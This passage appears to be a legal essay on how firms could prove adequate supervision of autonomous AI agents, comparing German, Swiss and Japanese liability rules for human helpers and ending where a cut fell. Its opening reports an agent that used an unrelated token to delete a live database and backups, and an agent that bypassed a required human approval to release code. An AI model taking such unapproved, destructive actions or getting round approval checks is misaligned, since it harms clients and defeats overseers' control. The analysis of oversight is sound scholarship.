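# What proof of adequate supervision over autonomous AI agents should require

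## Helpers, AI agents and the problem of proving supervision

A firm can be held liable for harm done by the people who carry out its work. Several civil-law systems (legal systems built around a written code, as in most of continental Europe) let a firm avoid this liability if it proves that it selected, instructed and supervised those people with care. Firms now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are software systems that plan and act over many steps with little human involvement in each. To use the same defence after an AI agent causes harm, a firm would have to prove that it supervised the agent adequately, and it is far from obvious what that proof should contain.

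### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database containing PocketOS's client data in about nine seconds.

The company's founder published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a credential mismatch blocked it. It then searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Unknown to the company, the token also gave full authority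 over its account at Railway, the firm that hosted the database, and a single command could delete the storage volume without confirmation. The backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, but the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane wrote the post before Railway recovered the data, so the lasting damage was smaller than it suggests. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane saying that Railway's chief executive got the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. Leib dates that news to Sunday. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*,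 reports that Crane confirmed it on Monday, and puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

According to Crane, PocketOS paid for the most expensive model on offer and wrote explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. But the rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in *git*, a program that tracks versions of code, which don't include deleting a volume at a hosting company. A court would need the full text of the rules to know what PocketOS had told the agent about databases. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real restrictions have to be built into the token system and the hosting company's software.

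Railway's account differs from Crane's on a point that would matter a good deal in court. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that a token could be limited to a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. He also conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used gave them none. Railway announced on 1 May, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that it had extended the 48 hours to that route too. Crane blamed the suppliers, while Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that much of the internet blamed Crane. Both could be right,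 since a supplier and its customer can both be careless.

It is not clear whether anyone was watching the agent as it deleted the data. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, says Crane was monitoring it at the time and could do nothing about it. Crane's own post doesn't mention this and describes only questioning the agent afterwards. The agent's answer, which Crane called a confession, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI systems generate text like this from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. An agent facing an angry user and a missing database will probably produce an apology whatever the cause was.

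### Who can be liable, and why the agent cannot

A *principal* is a person or firm that has a task done by someone or something else. A *helper* is a person who carries out the task under the principal's direction, such as a clerk whom a rental company employs to enter bookings. An AI agent can do the clerk's work, but it is not a helper in this sense, because it is not a person. (Lawyers also use "agent" for a human being who acts on another's behalf. Here an AI agent is always software.)

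In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community concluded that the features of AI agents that matter for liability are autonomy, planning and the ability to act through tools, for example by running a database query. Tool use separates an agent from an ordinary chatbot, because an agent can change the database itself, while a chatbot only produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

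An agent usually involves several companies. The *provider* develops the model or the agent and supplies it to others. The *deployer* uses it for its own purposes. In the April incident, PocketOS was the deployer, Anthropic provided the model, and the maker of Cursor provided the agent built on it. Railway supplied the infrastructure on which the agent acted. The IMDA group observed that the model's developer can shape its basic behaviour but cannot see how each customer will use it, while the deployer knows the use and sets the permissions but can do little about the basic behaviour.

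A claimant cannot sue the agent itself. Only a legal person can be a defendant, which means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and owe duties. An AI agent is neither, and it has no money to pay damages. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that penalties deter people because they care about their money and freedom, which AI agents by default do not. Kolt also reports an objection by the philosopher Matthew Oliver to giving an agent its own funds and training it to protect them, which is that the agent would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. That leaves the companies around the agent. For a client who has lost data, the deployer is normally the obvious one to sue, because the client has a contract with it.

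### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

Under *fault-based liability*, a defendant pays only if it failed to take due care. The usual example is negligence in the common law of England, Singapore or the United States. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. Kolt points to a version for principals in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. A principal is liable under this version for harm that results from its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the person who acts for it.

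Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took care. In the English case of Rylands v Fletcher (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the resulting rule makes a landowner liable for such an escape even without negligence. Some members of the IMDA group found this a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others were wary of classing AI agents as dangerous things. Where liability is fully strict, the deployer is liable even if it can prove careful supervision, so the question of what that proof should contain arises only where liability depends at least partly on fault.

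The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if a court has heard all the evidence and still cannot tell whether a deployer supervised its agent properly. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant bears this burden and so loses.

The burden of proof can be reversed by a *presumption*, a rule that a court takes some fact as true until the other side disproves it. If the court presumes that the deployer supervised badly, the client still has to prove its loss and the agent's part in it. The deployer then has to provide an *exculpatory proof* by showing that it took due care or that due care would not have prevented the harm. The civil-law rule on helpers works roughly this way.

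Which side bears the burden of proof matters more with AI agents than with most things, because the companies a claimant would sue hold so much of the evidence. Members of the IMDA group disagreed about how hard this makes a claimant's case. Some regarded difficulty of proof as an old problem that courts could handle case by case. Others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong inside a system whose behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. The remedies they raised included presumptions and duties to keep records. But a presumption only shifts the difficulty to the deployer, which then has to prove something about the supervision of a system it may not understand very well either.

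### Why supervision of an agent is hard to prove

Evidence of supervision is familiar when the helper is human. A manager can testify that they watched the work, and the personnel file contains performance reviews. Both depend on the helper working at a pace another person can follow.

An agent can act too quickly for a person to intervene in time. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 files a second. Even a supervisor ready to stop it would have lost thousands of files before reading the first few names. The deployer could instead make the agent wait for a person's approval at every step, but would then give up most of what it wanted from the agent. Kolt argues more generally that heavy reliance on human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of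 using agents. The IMDA group suggested requiring human approval for significant decisions and only monitoring routine ones. This is sensible, but someone has to decide beforehand which actions are significant.

Required approval steps can also fail in practice. In one case raised in the IMDA discussions, an agent fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise the release but was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement and released the fix. If the fix had caused damage, the company could truthfully have told a court that its procedures required a senior person's sign-off.

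Instructions to an agent are also weaker proof of supervision than instructions to a person. Abdelwahab writes that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Some work would also be hard to review even with plenty of time. Kolt gives the example of an agent that makes business decisions for an online shop, where it may be hard to say whether a given decision was a good one.

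Unlike a clerk, an AI agent can automatically keep a detailed record of everything it does, so its deployer may well have more evidence to present in court than any employer could assemble. The deployer will find it harder to show that a person or another program examined the agent's actions while there was still time to intervene.

Researchers' main response to the shortage of human attention is *scalable oversight*, a set of methods for supervising AI whose work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided. A common form uses additional AI systems to monitor the first one at the speed it works. Kolt calls this direction promising but potentially perilous, since the monitoring systems can fail in the same ways as the system they monitor, and people who trust them may check less themselves. Kolt also observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent them.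 For example, an alert that reaches an engineer ten seconds after a nine-second deletion comes too late to stop it.

### A hypothetical case

In this invented example, a firm sells booking software to car-rental companies and uses a provider's AI agents to maintain its clients' databases. The agents take 100,000 actions in a typical week, of which 20, or one in 5,000, would harm a client if nothing stopped them.

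Checking 100,000 actions a week at one minute each would take a person about 1,667 hours, or some 42 people working 40 hours each. They would spend nearly all of that time on actions with nothing wrong with them.

On the same figures, the firm's good record is nearly worthless as evidence of supervision, because 99.98% of the actions would be harmless with no supervision at all. The firm's supervision should be judged by what its precautions would do about the 20 harmful actions, given that the firm does not know in advance which ones they are.

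An agent deletes a client's bookings. Cars stand unrented, or customers turn up for cars that the client has given to someone else, and the client sues the firm. The client can prove that its bookings disappeared, and it can calculate its losses. But it does not know what instructions the agent had, what permissions the firm had given it, whether anyone was checking its work that day, or whether anyone could have stopped it. The firm and its provider hold whatever evidence exists on these points.

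## How civil law lets an employer prove careful selection and supervision

Since 1900, § 831 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* has made a principal liable for damage that a helper unlawfully inflicts on a third party while carrying out a task, unless the principal proves that it took reasonable care or that the damage would have occurred even with such care. This helps a client who cannot see inside the firm that harmed it, because the burden of proof is on the firm. The provision's wording covers only a principal who uses "another person", so whether it applies to AI agents is a separate question.

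Liability under § 831 is for the principal's own carelessness, which the court presumes. Under § 278 of the same code, however, a party that uses someone else to perform a contract is liable for that person's fault as if it were its own, and careful supervision is no defence. Customers can often sue on the contract, so § 831 matters most to people who have no contract with the principal, such as the owner of a parked car that a delivery van hits.

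### What the victim has to prove

The victim must first show that the defendant used the helper for a task. According to Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023), a study of liability for people, animals and machines that act independently, the helper must be subject to the defendant's instructions and hold a dependent position in its organisation. The victim must also show that the helper harmed something the law protects, above all life, body, health or property. Purely financial loss counts only in narrower cases, for example where the helper broke a statute meant to protect the victim. The victim does not have to prove that the helper was at fault.

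In BGH (1957), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on the case of a man who fell under a tram and lost his lower leg. He said the tram had started while he was climbing aboard. The company said he had been drunk and had tried to jump onto a moving tram. The evidence did not settle which account was true. The court held that staff who follow the traffic rules do not injure anyone unlawfully, but it required the company to prove that its staff had followed them. If the accident stayed unexplained, the company would be liable unless it could prove careful selection and supervision.

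The judges admitted that this put the victim of an employee in a better position than the victim of an employer who drives himself, because a claim against the employer as driver usually fails if the accident is unexplained. They thought the legislature had intended the difference as some compensation for a defence that was "usually successful". Mayrhofer reads the statute more narrowly, so that the reversed burden does not normally cover doubt about whether the helper acted carelessly, although a court may have other grounds for reversing the burden on that point too.

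Finally, the helper must have caused the harm in the course of the task. In BGH (1970), a business owner sent his brother to fetch ten tonnes of coal. The brother hitched a trailer to the lorry to avoid a second journey, and on a wet bend the trailer skidded across the road into a car. The owner said he had expressly forbidden the trailer. The court assumed this was true but still held him liable, because his brother had used the trailer to get the job done faster. A private joyride would have fallen outside the task. Mayrhofer defends this line of cases by arguing that when a helper ignores orders, the principal may well have chosen, instructed or supervised the helper badly. The principal has to make sure that helpers are both able and willing to follow its rules.

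### What the court presumes, and why

Once the victim has proved these things, the court presumes that the principal failed to take care and that this failure caused the damage. The BGH said in the tram case that the employee "must be considered to have been unfit for his task" until the employer proves otherwise.

The most widely accepted reason for this presumption is that the business, unlike the victim, has access to the evidence. Mayrhofer adds two more reasons, one of which is that a wrong judgment hurts the principal less than it might seem, because a principal is typically a business that profits from the helper's work, can insure itself and can pass the cost on to its customers.

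The other reason for the presumption is that the principal more likely than not fell short of the law's high standard, given that the victim must already have shown that the helper did unlawful damage in the course of the work. Most German writers reject this argument, and Mayrhofer concedes that it does not hold in every case. The doubt seems justified, at least for large employers. A careful company with a thousand drivers will still have some accidents, and one accident is weak evidence of how the company supervises them. But the difference in access to evidence is enough to justify the presumption without the argument from probability.

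### The duties in the code and the duties the courts added

The wording of § 831 covers care in selecting the helper and, where the principal has to provide equipment or manage the work, care in doing so. It contains no general duty to supervise.

German courts read a duty of supervision into § 831. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court before 1945, reasoned in 1911 and again in 1930 that a helper has to be suitable for the whole time he works, not just when he is hired. A principal can know this only by watching the helper, and has to instruct him if he shows a weakness. Mayrhofer reports that German lawyers now broadly agree that § 831 includes supervision and, where necessary, instruction, though a few would put supervision under other provisions.

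How much supervision a principal owes depends on the case, especially on how dangerous the helper's task is. In ordinary life people may rely on others to be careful because they cannot check, but a principal can question its helper and watch him work, so it may rely on him only to a limited extent. Even a helper with a long good record needs some checking, though occasional spot checks are usually enough.

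### The butcher and the bus company

In BGH (1966), a butcher's employee carelessly drove into a parked vehicle while making deliveries. The vehicle's owner sued the butcher, who argued that he had supervised his driver properly. The owner objected that the butcher had not proved a single unexpected or covert inspection.

The court accepted that drivers often need such inspections, but it ruled for the butcher. It found that he and his brother had ridden along so often that the driver no longer thought of their presence as an inspection and drove as he usually did. They had found nothing to object to. It helped the butcher that the claimant did not dispute the facts about these rides. The court considered that following the driver now and then in another car would have added nothing, since an observer sees less from there, and that special inspections of the kind large businesses carry out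 would have been excessive. It also referred to a very similar case, in which it had been enough that a driver had gone about two years without an accident and that the owner or his representative had often travelled with him.

The bus company in BGH (1969) had a harder task. One of its buses had stopped too far from the kerb for passengers to step straight in. A sixty-year-old woman stepped into the road to board and slipped on ice. As she was getting up, the conductor gave the signal to leave, the driver pulled away and the bus hit her.

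A witness for the company testified that drivers learned in training how to behave in such conditions. The court held that this was not enough, because pulling away from an icy stop is so dangerous. The company should have reminded its crews continually, or at least kept a written notice within their reach that described this danger and how to avoid it. It offered no evidence of either. The witness also described inspections, but these had not focused on how drivers pull away or on the attention that icy stops need. The company also could not show that it had sometimes inspected without warning and sometimes covertly, which normally requires inspectors whom the driver does not know. The court expected this of a public transport company because of its special responsibility.

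The court relied on both the size of the business and the danger, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the different outcomes. The quality of the evidence also differed. The butcher could describe how one driver drove, while the bus company could not connect its programme to the situation in which the woman was hurt.

### Proof through an intermediary

The owner of a large business cannot personally supervise every employee. In BGH (1951), the manager of an estate told a sixteen-year-old farm labourer to transport petrol with a horse and cart. The horse bolted and seriously injured the claimant. The appeal court held the estate's owner liable because he had paid no attention to the trip. It also thought the manager's instruction to drive carefully was too general for a boy that age with a difficult horse on a disused road.

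The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed about the owner. The manager had hired the boy and supervised his work. The court held that in such a business, the owner needs to prove only that he carefully selected and supervised the manager. German lawyers call this the decentralised exculpatory proof. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the owner had done so.

Critics had attacked the rule before the Reichsgericht applied it. They wanted the owner to prove also that the manager had chosen his subordinates carefully. Otherwise a rich business could escape liability by placing managers between itself and its workers, leaving the victim to sue people who could not pay. They also pointed to § 278, under which the owner would have been liable for the manager's fault if there had been a contract.

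The BGH replied that the code deliberately treats contracts and accidents between strangers differently. It added that § 831 does not distinguish businesses by size. Large enterprises already existed when the legislature passed the code, and their owners could not have supervised every worker, so the legislature would have written a special rule for them if it had wanted one. These arguments concern what the legislature decided and do not answer the complaint that the result is unfair.

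Mayrhofer offers a better defence. Under § 831(2), someone who takes over the principal's duties by contract takes on the same liability. If that includes a manager, the victim can sue the manager, who must then prove that he supervised the labourer carefully. But the prevailing view in Germany is that § 831(2) does not cover managers inside a company, or covers them only under certain conditions. Even on Mayrhofer's view, the victim may end up suing someone with little money. Mayrhofer answers that employment law often obliges the employer to cover the employee's liability, so the employer may end up paying. § 831 itself does not provide that protection, and under the code's default rule in § 840(2), the employee bears the whole loss as between employee and employer.

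### How the duty to organise narrowed the rule

The 1951 judgment itself limited the rule. The owner did not have to supervise the boy, but the BGH held that he had to set up a system of controls to ensure reasonable supervision. If the organisation was defective, he would be liable under § 823, the code's general provision on negligence, and proving that he had taken care over the manager would not help him.

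Five years later, BGH (1956) applied the same idea to a case about snow clearing. A man visiting his sister in Hamburg slipped on an unsanded path and broke his thigh. The company that owned the building had made its ground-floor tenants responsible for clearing the path through a standard clause in their leases. One of these tenants was a 76-year-old widow, and people had complained about her sanding before the accident. The company had one building manager to check the work at thirty buildings in three housing blocks, which were six to ten minutes' walk apart.

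The court did not object to the company using tenants for the work, but the company itself still had a duty to keep the path safe. Having a supervisor did not protect the company, because the court looked at whether one person could do the job, and one manager was obviously too few for so many buildings. With proper supervision, the company would have learned of the complaints.

Mayrhofer reports that in 1967 the Bundesgerichtshof left open whether the rule still applied, and held that a company cannot escape liability by handing its overall supervision to a senior employee, however carefully it chose that person. In a 1973 case about a firework, the court required proof of care over the workers who had made the specific item that caused the damage, which is hard to reconcile with the 1951 judgment. Mayrhofer considers it unclear whether the courts still apply the rule.

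The duty to organise also grows with the business. The more often people and machines pass work to one another, the more can go wrong, so the principal must compensate with general rules on selection, supervision and instruction. It must also assign responsibilities clearly, so that no one assumes that someone else is supervising.

Under § 823, however, the victim normally bears the burden of proof, which is a disadvantage compared with § 831. Courts sometimes reverse the burden under § 823 too, as the Bundesgerichtshof did for manufacturers in 1968. Mayrhofer would allow this where the defendant has better access to the evidence, a breach is more likely than not, and a mistaken judgment would not burden the defendant unreasonably.

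### When care would have made no difference

A principal that was careless, or that cannot prove it was careful, can still avoid liability by proving that the damage would have occurred even if it had taken care. The Reichsgericht accepted this defence where the judge was convinced that even a well-chosen and well-supervised employee could not have acted differently. If a child runs out in front of a van and no driver could have stopped in time, it makes no difference that the employer never checked the driver's licence.

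The law is less clear when the employer overlooked one weakness and a different one caused the harm. Mayrhofer discusses an employer who should have noticed that an employee was prone to alcoholism. The employee then causes an accident while sober, through carelessness nobody could have foreseen. In decisions from 1960 onwards, the Bundesgerichtshof has held that the overlooked weakness need not be the one that led to the damage, so this employer would be liable.

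Mayrhofer disagrees with the court and compares the employer to a carmaker that sells a car with faulty brakes. The carmaker is not liable for an accident in which the brakes played no part, and Mayrhofer argues that an employer who is liable only for its own fault should not be treated more harshly. Other writers defend the court by pointing out that § 831 combines a wrong by the employer with a wrong by the helper.

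The disagreement is about when carelessness causes damage. The carelessness here was a cause in the sense that a careful employer would not have let this man drive, and the accident would then not have happened, at least not in this way. But Mayrhofer requires a link between the damage and what made the conduct careless. Letting an alcoholic drive is careless because he might drive drunk, and this man was sober. The difference matters to an employer who has skipped a check, because Mayrhofer, unlike the court, would let it escape liability by proving that the check would have revealed only a problem unrelated to the damage.

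### The Swiss manhole frame

Swiss law has a similar rule in Article 55 of the Code of Obligations. An employer is liable for damage that its employees or other staff cause in their work, unless it proves that it took all due care to avoid this type of damage or that the damage would have occurred even with such care. The article doesn't list specific duties, but Swiss courts have traditionally divided the required care into choosing, instructing and supervising staff.

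In 1984 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court went further in BGE 110 II 456, a judgment on an employer's liability for damage caused by product defects. On 14 October 1980 builders were using an excavator to lift a 690-kilogram concrete manhole frame when one of the two steel loops holding it tore out of the concrete. The frame fell and crushed a worker's right foot. He spent about three months in hospital and was left with a permanent disability. He sued the company that had made the frame.

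An expert found three defects. The loop sat at an angle, so one end carried most of the load. That end was about 11 centimetres long, while the other measured 15. The concrete also did not fully surround the steel. Somebody had probably knocked the loop while the concrete was hardening, which a touch with a trowel could do, and nobody had compacted the concrete again afterwards. None of this was visible from outside, and nobody knew which worker had made the frame.

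The court in Bern had dismissed the claim because the workers were experienced, a foreman made spot checks, and it would have been unrealistic to have someone watch them all day. The Federal Supreme Court largely agreed on these points. It saw good reasons to say that the company should have warned its workers how dangerous a small slip could be, but it applied the causation defence to that one duty and accepted that a warning would not have prevented this slip.

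The company still lost. The court held that an employer must organise the work suitably and, where necessary, inspect the finished product, as well as choose, instruct and supervise its workers. The company argued that it moved every frame to the storage yard by its loops, which came close to a test. The court rejected this because a real test would apply more than the normal load. For the same reason, it was not persuaded by the fact that the defective loop had already held at least twice.

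The judges were not sure that a proper test was feasible, since the extra load might loosen a sound loop. They did not need to decide this, because if the company could not test the loops, it had to choose a design that made it almost certain the loops would not tear out. Such a design was available at little extra cost. The company had been bending the ends of its loops into barbs since 1979 or 1980, and it later used three loops instead of two on frames of this kind. But the frame it delivered in September 1980 had two loops and no barbs.

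The court also cautioned that, although it is usually easy to see after an accident what would have prevented it, this must not lead to demands that no employer could meet. It is debatable whether the court followed its own advice. One point in the court's favour is that the company had already been changing its design at around the time of the accident. But the company lost even though the court found no decisive fault in how it had chosen, instructed or supervised its workers. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Federal Supreme Court, 9 October 1984 (Schachtrahmen-case)* describes the decision as one of two that set much more severe standards than earlier Swiss law.

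### A defence that survives mainly on paper

Japan's Civil Code of 1898 drew heavily on the drafts of the German code, although Matsumoto notes in *Tort law in Japan* (2015) that its rules on liability for wrongs also contain a good deal of French law. Article 715, in Monolith Law Office's translation, makes an employer liable for damage that an employee causes to a third party in the execution of the business. The employer is not liable if it exercised due care in selecting and supervising the employee, or if the damage would have occurred even with due care. The Japanese article explicitly includes supervision, which the courts had to add in Germany.

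The employer must raise and prove the defence. In a case about a farmer whose son caused an accident while working on the farm, the Supreme Court of Japan held that merely denying the claim was not enough. It also held that the son counted as an employee because he was working in his father's business under his father's direction.

In practice the defence hardly ever succeeds, and Japanese courts have long disregarded it. The article's wording still bases liability on fault, but the result is close to strict liability for an employer whose employee has negligently hurt someone at work.

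Shibata (柴田), in *民法715条に基づく使用者の負担および使用者と被用者との求償関係に関する一考察（一）*, analyses a judgment of 28 February 2020 in which the Supreme Court of Japan recognised that the employer may have to bear all or part of the loss itself. An employee who has paid the victim can therefore claim an appropriate amount back from the employer. Under the German code's default rule, by contrast, the helper alone bears the loss between the two.

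### Systems without the defence

Many legal systems do not allow this defence. In France and Italy, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it proves that it chose and supervised them carefully. The common law of England and the United States reaches much the same result through *vicarious liability*, under which one person is liable for another's wrong. The claimant normally still has to prove that the employee committed a wrong, usually by acting carelessly.

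Austria has a third approach. Under Article 1315 of its Civil Code, someone who uses an unfit helper for their affairs is liable for the damage the helper causes to others. Liability depends on whether the helper was fit for the work, not on how carefully the employer chose them. Mayrhofer reports that Austrian courts usually look for habitual unfitness, although a single failure can be enough if the circumstances suggest habitual carelessness.

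In *The Boundaries of Strict Liability in European Tort Law*, a comparison of twelve European legal systems, Werro and Palmer (2004) write of "the predominance of vicarious liability" and ask whether liability based on the employer's own fault is in retreat. The German and Japanese experience suggests that it is. Japanese judges stopped accepting proof of careful selection and supervision, while German judges kept adding to what that proof must contain. An employer in France or England may still want evidence of careful supervision for its insurer or regulator, but that evidence will not defeat the victim's claim.

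### What the cases demand

Where the defence survives, how much an employer must prove depends on the risk. Riding along, as the butcher did, would have been little use to the bus company, which had many drivers and icy stops. The BGH thought it excessive to expect a butcher to carry out the inspections required of a large business. Work that is harmless in itself can also create a risk later. The Swiss court demanded more care in setting a steel loop in wet concrete because a mistake could later injure the people who used the frame.

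The evidence also has to show how the helper ordinarily behaves. Covert inspections can show this, whereas a driver who knows that an inspector is on board will drive carefully. The butcher got the same information by being there so often that his driver stopped noticing him.

Evidence of good conduct in ordinary conditions may still not be enough. Pulling away correctly from a thousand dry stops does not show what a driver will do when someone has fallen on the ice. The manhole frame had also held under its normal load. If the danger arises in an unusual situation, the employer needs evidence about that situation or must change the work so that a mistake there does less harm.

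The German judges have refused to turn any of this into a list. According to the 1966 judgment, "no simple catalogue of required measures can be given". An employer therefore cannot easily know in advance whether it has done enough, but a list would make it easy to comply only on paper. The Hamburg landlord had assigned duties in writing and had a building manager to check on them, yet the path was still often not properly sanded.

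## Whether the rule for human helpers applies to AI agents

The butcher's driver, the bus crew and the unknown worker who set the steel loop were all people. The booking-software firm in the invented example uses AI agents for work that it might otherwise give to a clerk, and it would be odd if this alone improved its position in court. In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the European Commission, published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. Finding 18 of the report recommends that when a business uses autonomous technology as it would otherwise use a human helper, its liability should match its liability for the helper.

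The idea behind applying the rule for human helpers to AI agents is called *functional equivalence*. If a firm would be liable for a person's mistake, it should be equally liable for the same mistake by a machine doing the same job. Otherwise victims would receive less compensation just because the firm had replaced its staff with software.

The recommendation applies each country's existing rule for helpers, so it does not settle whether careful supervision is a defence. The experts obscure this with an example in which a hospital has complied with every possible duty of care, but its surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. They would hold the hospital liable "in any case". But under § 831, a hospital that could prove it had taken the same care with a human surgeon would escape liability, so the example only fits countries, or contracts, where careful supervision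 is no defence.

The experts also proposed duties that apply whether or not a machine counts as a helper. Anyone who operates one should choose a system that suits the task and their own skills, monitor it and maintain it. For example, a retailer that keeps flying delivery drones in a foreseeable storm is at fault under ordinary rules if one falls on a passer-by. The experts would require the operator to disprove fault where the victim would find it disproportionately difficult or expensive to prove what care was due and that the operator fell short of it. A deployer could therefore have to prove its supervision even if a court refused to treat its agent as a helper.

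### Whether an agent can count as a "person"

Both § 831 and its contractual counterpart, § 278, apply to someone who uses another person as a helper. Wagner (2019) concluded in a presentation to the German Ethics Council that no rule in current German law attributes a robot's behaviour to its user. A court could still extend a rule by *analogy* to a case outside its wording if the legislature left the gap unintentionally and the case resembles those the rule covers in the respects that matter. Wagner rejected an analogy to the rule on animals in § 833 and raised the possibility of treating a robot as a "digital helper" under § 831 instead.

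The comparison with animals is relevant because German law, as Mayrhofer points out, distinguishes between two kinds of animal keeper. A pet owner is strictly liable, but the keeper of an animal used for work is only presumed to be at fault, so a farmer can escape liability by proving careful supervision. A firm that uses an AI agent for its business could therefore escape liability through some version of this proof, whether the agent is compared to a human helper or to an animal. Mayrhofer classes a user's liability for a machine under present law as liability for fault, separate from the manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

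Lohmann and Preßler make the fullest case for an analogy in contract law. Their paper, *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter* (2021), examines § 278 of the German Civil Code and the equivalent Swiss rule, Article 101 of the Code of Obligations. They concede that an AI system is not a person under either rule. The German code ties personhood to the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which even a partnership has but an AI system lacks.

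But they argue that the reason for the rule also applies to AI. Whether a firm delegates its work to a clerk or a program, it exposes the customer to an actor the customer did not choose and cannot control or assess. The firm, however, can anticipate what might go wrong and take precautions.

According to Lohmann and Preßler, a leading Swiss commentary argues that the legislature knew about machines and still wrote the rule only for persons, so there is no unintended gap. They reply that nothing in the legislative history shows that anyone considered the question. The dispute hardly matters for AI agents, because the commentary accepts that there may be a gap for robots and self-learning algorithms, which the legislature could not have had in mind.

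Another objection is that judges would in effect be granting software legal capacity, a decision that belongs to the legislature. Lohmann and Preßler answer that an analogy extends a single legal consequence and leaves the software's status unchanged. This seems right, because § 278 does not make the helper pay anyone, so the rule can work even if the helper cannot own money.

*Artificial Intelligence in Contractual Performance* (Džipković, 2026) argues that an AI system cannot be a helper without legal personality, and that calling it one would change nothing because only the debtor could be liable anyway. But Džipković's own example suggests that it could change who bears the loss. A company properly configures and maintains an AI system that inspects electronic components for a customer, but the system passes defective parts. If the system is only a tool, the company is not at fault and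 the customer bears the loss, although the company would be liable if an employee had carelessly passed the same parts. Treating the system as a helper would make the company liable here too, as long as software's actions can count as careless.

### Where a tool becomes a helper

Few people would argue that a firm should be liable for its vacuum cleaner as it is for an employee. Hacker's *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) discusses a cleaning company whose vacuum cleaner, until then in perfect order, explodes and destroys a customer's vase. On the prevailing German view, the company is liable only if it chose, used or maintained the machine carelessly. Otherwise the customer has to claim against the manufacturer.

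Hacker would apply the rule for human helpers only to autonomous machines. A robot that responds to new situations in ways nobody programmed in detail creates the kind of risk that employees create, so the firm should answer for it as it would for an employee. A robot that follows fixed rules to move around a flat is only automated and remains a tool. The analogy with employees also covers only the robot's decisions, so product liability would apply if the robot exploded because of bad soldering.

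Many systems fall between tool and helper. Hacker would treat a system as a helper if people can intervene only at isolated points and it does most of the risky work on its own. If a person still has to correct it in many critical situations, as in a trial run, it remains a tool, and the firm is liable for that person's carelessness instead. A firm could not turn its agent back into a tool by naming a supervisor who hardly ever intervenes.

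Lohmann and Preßler give less weight to how sophisticated the system is, since human helpers also range from unskilled labourers to specialists. They ask whether the firm delegated part of what it owed. They propose adding a sentence to § 278 that would cover any "technical application" a debtor uses to perform its obligations, including simple machines.

The PocketOS agent would probably be a helper under either test. The company gave it a task, and it found the token and decided to delete the volume without anyone programming or approving those steps.

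### Why the contractual rule matters to the choice

The booking firm's clients have contracts with it, so § 278 would govern most of their claims, and careful supervision is no defence under that section. Lohmann and Preßler stress that the legislature intended this, because it did not want a firm to escape its contractual liability merely by organising the work well. If an AI agent is not a helper, the firm is liable only for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or monitoring it, which in effect reduces its contractual promise to organising the work properly.

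The analogy therefore has opposite effects on the exculpatory proof in the two areas of law:

| | The agent is a tool | The agent is treated as a helper |
|---|---|---|
| **The victim has a contract with the deployer** | The deployer escapes liability by proving that it was not careless itself (§ 280) | Proof of careful supervision does not help the deployer (§ 278) |
| **The victim is a stranger** | The victim normally has to prove that the deployer was careless (§ 823) | The deployer escapes liability by proving careful selection and supervision (§ 831) |

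The analogy leaves the victim better off in both rows. But if a court used § 831 as the model for every claim about AI agents, it would give deployers a defence against their own customers that deployers do not have when an employee makes the mistake.

Hacker expects § 831 to matter much less than § 278 if courts accept both analogies. This is probably true for the booking firm. A traveller who finds no car at the counter has no contract with the firm, but the loss is usually only financial, and § 831 rarely covers such losses. A stranger whose data the agent deletes may also have difficulty recovering damages. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would allow such claims mainly where the deletion is intentional, breaks a rule meant to prevent such damage, or interferes with property in the storage medium or a similarly protected interest. Proof of supervision under § 831 becomes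 important when an agent can injure strangers or damage their property, for example by controlling vehicles or machinery.

### How software can be at fault

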